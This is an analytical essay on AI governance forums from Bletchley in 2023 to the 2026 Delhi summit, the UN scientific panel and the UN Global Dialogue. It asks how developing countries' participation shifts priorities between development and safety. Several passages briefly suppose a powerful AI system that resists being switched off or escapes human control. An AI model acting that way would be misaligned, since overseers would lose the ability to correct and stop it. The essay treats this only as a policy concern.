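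They added many issues that had been marginal at Bletchley. Countries that rely on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. Developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages in use worldwide. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

Some of these additions are also safety problems. The panel found that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. It also warned that existing safeguards may miss local forms of misuse, such as an AI-powered scam run through East African mobile-money services in a local language. A Kenyan regulator who asks for testing in Swahili is therefore asking for both access to working AI and better protection against misuse.

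The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva days after the panel published its report. The General Assembly had already set its seven themes, which appear on the form that organisations used to send in their views:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- building countries' AI capacity;
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
- making different countries' approaches work together;
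- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

| | Misuse and loss of control | Access and development |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Main subject | Mentioned, but not the focus of joint work |
| India AI Impact Summit, 2026 | Falls mostly under one theme of seven | Runs through most of the other themes |
| UN scientific panel's report, 2026 | Kept, with more on AI agents | Added at length |
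| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | Fits the themes on safe AI and human oversight | Fits the themes on capacity, wider implications and open models |

Safety has become less dominant since Bletchley but is still on the agenda. The absence of armed conflict is more striking. Experts from Africa and Latin America ranked it first in the UN's poll, and it leads the reweighted list, yet no theme of the New Delhi Declaration or the Global Dialogue covers it. A forum can therefore admit many more countries and still leave out the harm their experts rank highest, perhaps because governments prefer to discuss weapons elsewhere or not at all.

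### The argument that participation brings development forward

The South Centre presents the Delhi summit as proof that developing countries' priorities can move to the centre of the global agenda. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. It warns that developing countries could become dependent on external systems, some trained on those countries' own data.

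*Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) sets out three priorities for the panel: AI's effects on economies and societies, access to AI and a share of its benefits, and the confusing number of separate forums on AI. Danish, a programme officer at the South Centre, wants the panel to work out how much value AI companies extract from developing countries' data, and to check whether firms profit from AI by replacing workers or by making them more productive.

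These are different questions from Bletchley's, and answering them would take some of the panel's limited time. In Delhi, Guterres also called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The UN's advisory body had recommended such a fund in 2024.

The Delhi summit is less convincing evidence about participation. Its other outcomes are mainly charters, voluntary platforms and guides, and the South Centre itself calls the declaration's language "aspirational". The summit changed what governments talked about, but nobody has yet shown that it brought money or computing power to a poor country.

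People who put development first can also care about other risks. Danish also asks the panel to identify emerging risks and help build guardrails. Someone who wants affordable AI for Kenyan clinics can also want AI that people can switch off. These goals compete mainly for time and money, and the South Centre's documents don't show how its members would divide that time and money.

### The argument that participation adds support for firm limits

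Civil society groups from developing countries put bans much nearer the top. The first outcome the Global South Alliance requested in its written submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), was a set of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that no country should permit. The Alliance also wanted governments to agree on how to implement moratoria. Its *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026) names mass surveillance and sexual deepfakes made without consent as targets.

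The form let each organisation choose up to four of the seven themes. The Global South Alliance chose safe AI, social and economic implications, compatible rules, and human rights. It did not choose capacity-building, the theme closest to the South Centre's main concern, although it asked for financing and training elsewhere in its submission.

One of the Alliance's reasons applies especially to poorer countries. It warned of "ethics dumping", in which companies try out experimental AI where no rules exist, and complained that people have no good way to hold a foreign company to account. A small regulator without the staff to assess each new system might find a flat ban easier to enforce.

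But these red lines have little to do with loss of control. The same submission asks the Dialogue to move beyond a "narrow focus" on AI safety and address harms that people in the Global South already experience, such as the exploitation of data labelers. A ban on mass surveillance would cover simple face-recognition software but wouldn't stop a company from training a powerful system that resists being switched off.

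In 2024, by contrast, the United Nations advisory body listed the prospect of "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems" as a possible reason to create a stronger international agency, and suggested that enforceable red lines might eventually need a global mechanism. A Nigerian human-rights lawyer and a Canadian safety researcher could therefore both campaign for red lines but disagree about where to draw them. Working together might still help both, because a body with the power to enforce one ban could later enforce another.

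It is also unclear whether region explains the Alliance's position. Digital-rights groups in Europe have campaigned against mass surveillance for years. The Alliance was one of five coalitions behind the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which sets out the coalitions' shared priorities after the Dialogue. The Alliance and the South Centre may differ because the South Centre works for governments, which tend to want resources, while the Alliance represents campaigners, who tend to want limits on governments and companies. Neither group measured public opinion, but Indian participants in one deliberative forum became more supportive of government rules for AI glasses in public places.

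### Where access and limits meet

Developing countries might accept limits in exchange for access. The United Nations advisory body cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections get help with nuclear energy and medicine. The advisory body suggested that a future AI agreement could similarly combine enforceable red lines with shared research and benefits.

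If such a bargain were possible, more participation could strengthen safety rules even if the new participants cared mostly about development, because they would have a reason to sign. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) starts from a related principle in climate diplomacy, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but richer ones have more. Its argument, however, is about redress for past extraction, not a trade.

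The nuclear comparison has limits, as the advisory body acknowledged. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI weapons may be neither expensive to build nor hard to hide. Companies also control much of the most powerful AI, so governments can't simply promise to share it.

With open-weight AI models, which developers let anyone download and modify, expanding access conflicts with enforcing limits. The United Nations panel noted that these models let a country keep sensitive data at home, and that the foreign developer can't withdraw them later. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see or stop the misuse.

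If countries that fear dependence gained more influence, support for open models could well grow, leaving fewer ways to prevent misuse once models become dangerous. Safety policy could change in this way even if every delegation ranked the risks in the same order. The panel treats the safety gap between open and closed models as a problem to solve, but doesn't say which kind of model its members from developing countries would favour if the gap remained.

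### Host, geopolitics, industry or participation?

The four forums differ in much more than who took part. Both AI and the politics around it changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of participation, but the details make some explanations more plausible than others.

The choice of host explains the change of emphasis in Delhi better than the number of countries taking part does. India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia all signed the Bletchley Declaration, but development still wasn't its main subject. The summits had also dropped the word "safety" from their title before a developing country hosted one. South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and France held the AI Action Summit in 2025. But India co-chaired the French summit, so it may already have had some influence there.

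Hosting a summit is a powerful form of participation because the host names the event, organises the working groups and leads the drafting. If hosting is what changed the agenda in Delhi, letting Kenya or Brazil host the next summit might change far more than inviting another 50 delegations to one in London.

Geopolitics probably mattered too. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. After that, any host that wanted American support had a reason to play down safety rules, regardless of which other countries took part. This could explain why safety received less attention, but not why the host emphasised development instead of trade, defence or scientific research.

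Industry's influence is clearest in the commitments companies made. At the Seoul summit, leading developers promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to set risk thresholds beyond which they wouldn't develop or release a model. In Delhi, according to the South Centre, companies committed to improving understanding of how people use AI and to strengthening testing across languages and cultures. Both Delhi commitments could help users in developing countries. They are also much easier for a company to accept than a promise to halt a model, and better performance in Hindi or Swahili brings in customers.

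Companies have less reason to support other items on developing countries' lists, such as transferring technology or keeping more of the value of data in the country it came from. Neither appears in the two Delhi commitments. Companies may influence which new priorities become commitments, even if they didn't put development on the agenda. One summit is weak evidence for that, and companies might have made the same offer to any host.

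The UN panel's report offers the strongest case that broader participation changes priorities. No single country hosted the panel, its mandate is scientific, and its members don't need to please a summit's sponsor. The report discusses languages, dependence and weak regulators at length, as one would expect from a group with eight African members. But the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a product of the Bletchley process, already had a section on the global divide in AI research.

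The UN panel's leadership could also explain why it kept loss of control. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, also leads the International AI Safety Report, and loss of control might have received less space under someone else. But members from every region broadly agreed to the text, and Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa, has been just as blunt about the dangers, warning in UN News' *‘The science is here’* that on the current trajectory "humanity will fail to realise the gains" that AI promises. The panel is therefore decent evidence that a more representative group of specialists won't drop loss of control, though it isn't much evidence of what governments would do.

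### Attending and setting the agenda

Groups from developing countries don't expect attendance alone to change much. In *SC Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance Apr 2026* (2026), the South Centre asked for developing countries to help set the Dialogue's agenda as well as join its discussions. The Global South Alliance wants affected communities to shape priorities from the outset. It also lists practical obstacles, including travel costs, visas, slow internet connections and documents in too few languages. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that the Alliance and the Global Digital Justice Forum went further in July, calling for "a South-led AI paradigm".

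Countries don't always use their votes on AI governance. When the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, two voted against and two abstained, according to the South Centre. The remaining 72 of the 193 member states cast no vote. Some may have had no objection and seen no need to turn up, but the vote decided who would assess AI's risks for the whole world.

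Lack of expertise may limit participation more than lack of access to meetings. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical staff to assess the most advanced models or to take a meaningful part in governing them. A delegate without such advisers can speak with confidence about lost jobs or failing translation tools, but must rely on others to judge whether an AI agent could escape control. The low priority given to loss of control might then reflect who has the expertise to raise it. If so, training and national testing institutes, which developing countries request mostly to support development, could lead them to give safety higher priority.

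Delegations to the first Global Dialogue had little chance to use even the shared evidence, because the panel's report came out less than a week before they met. They should have more time before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel's next annual report will inform that meeting, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.
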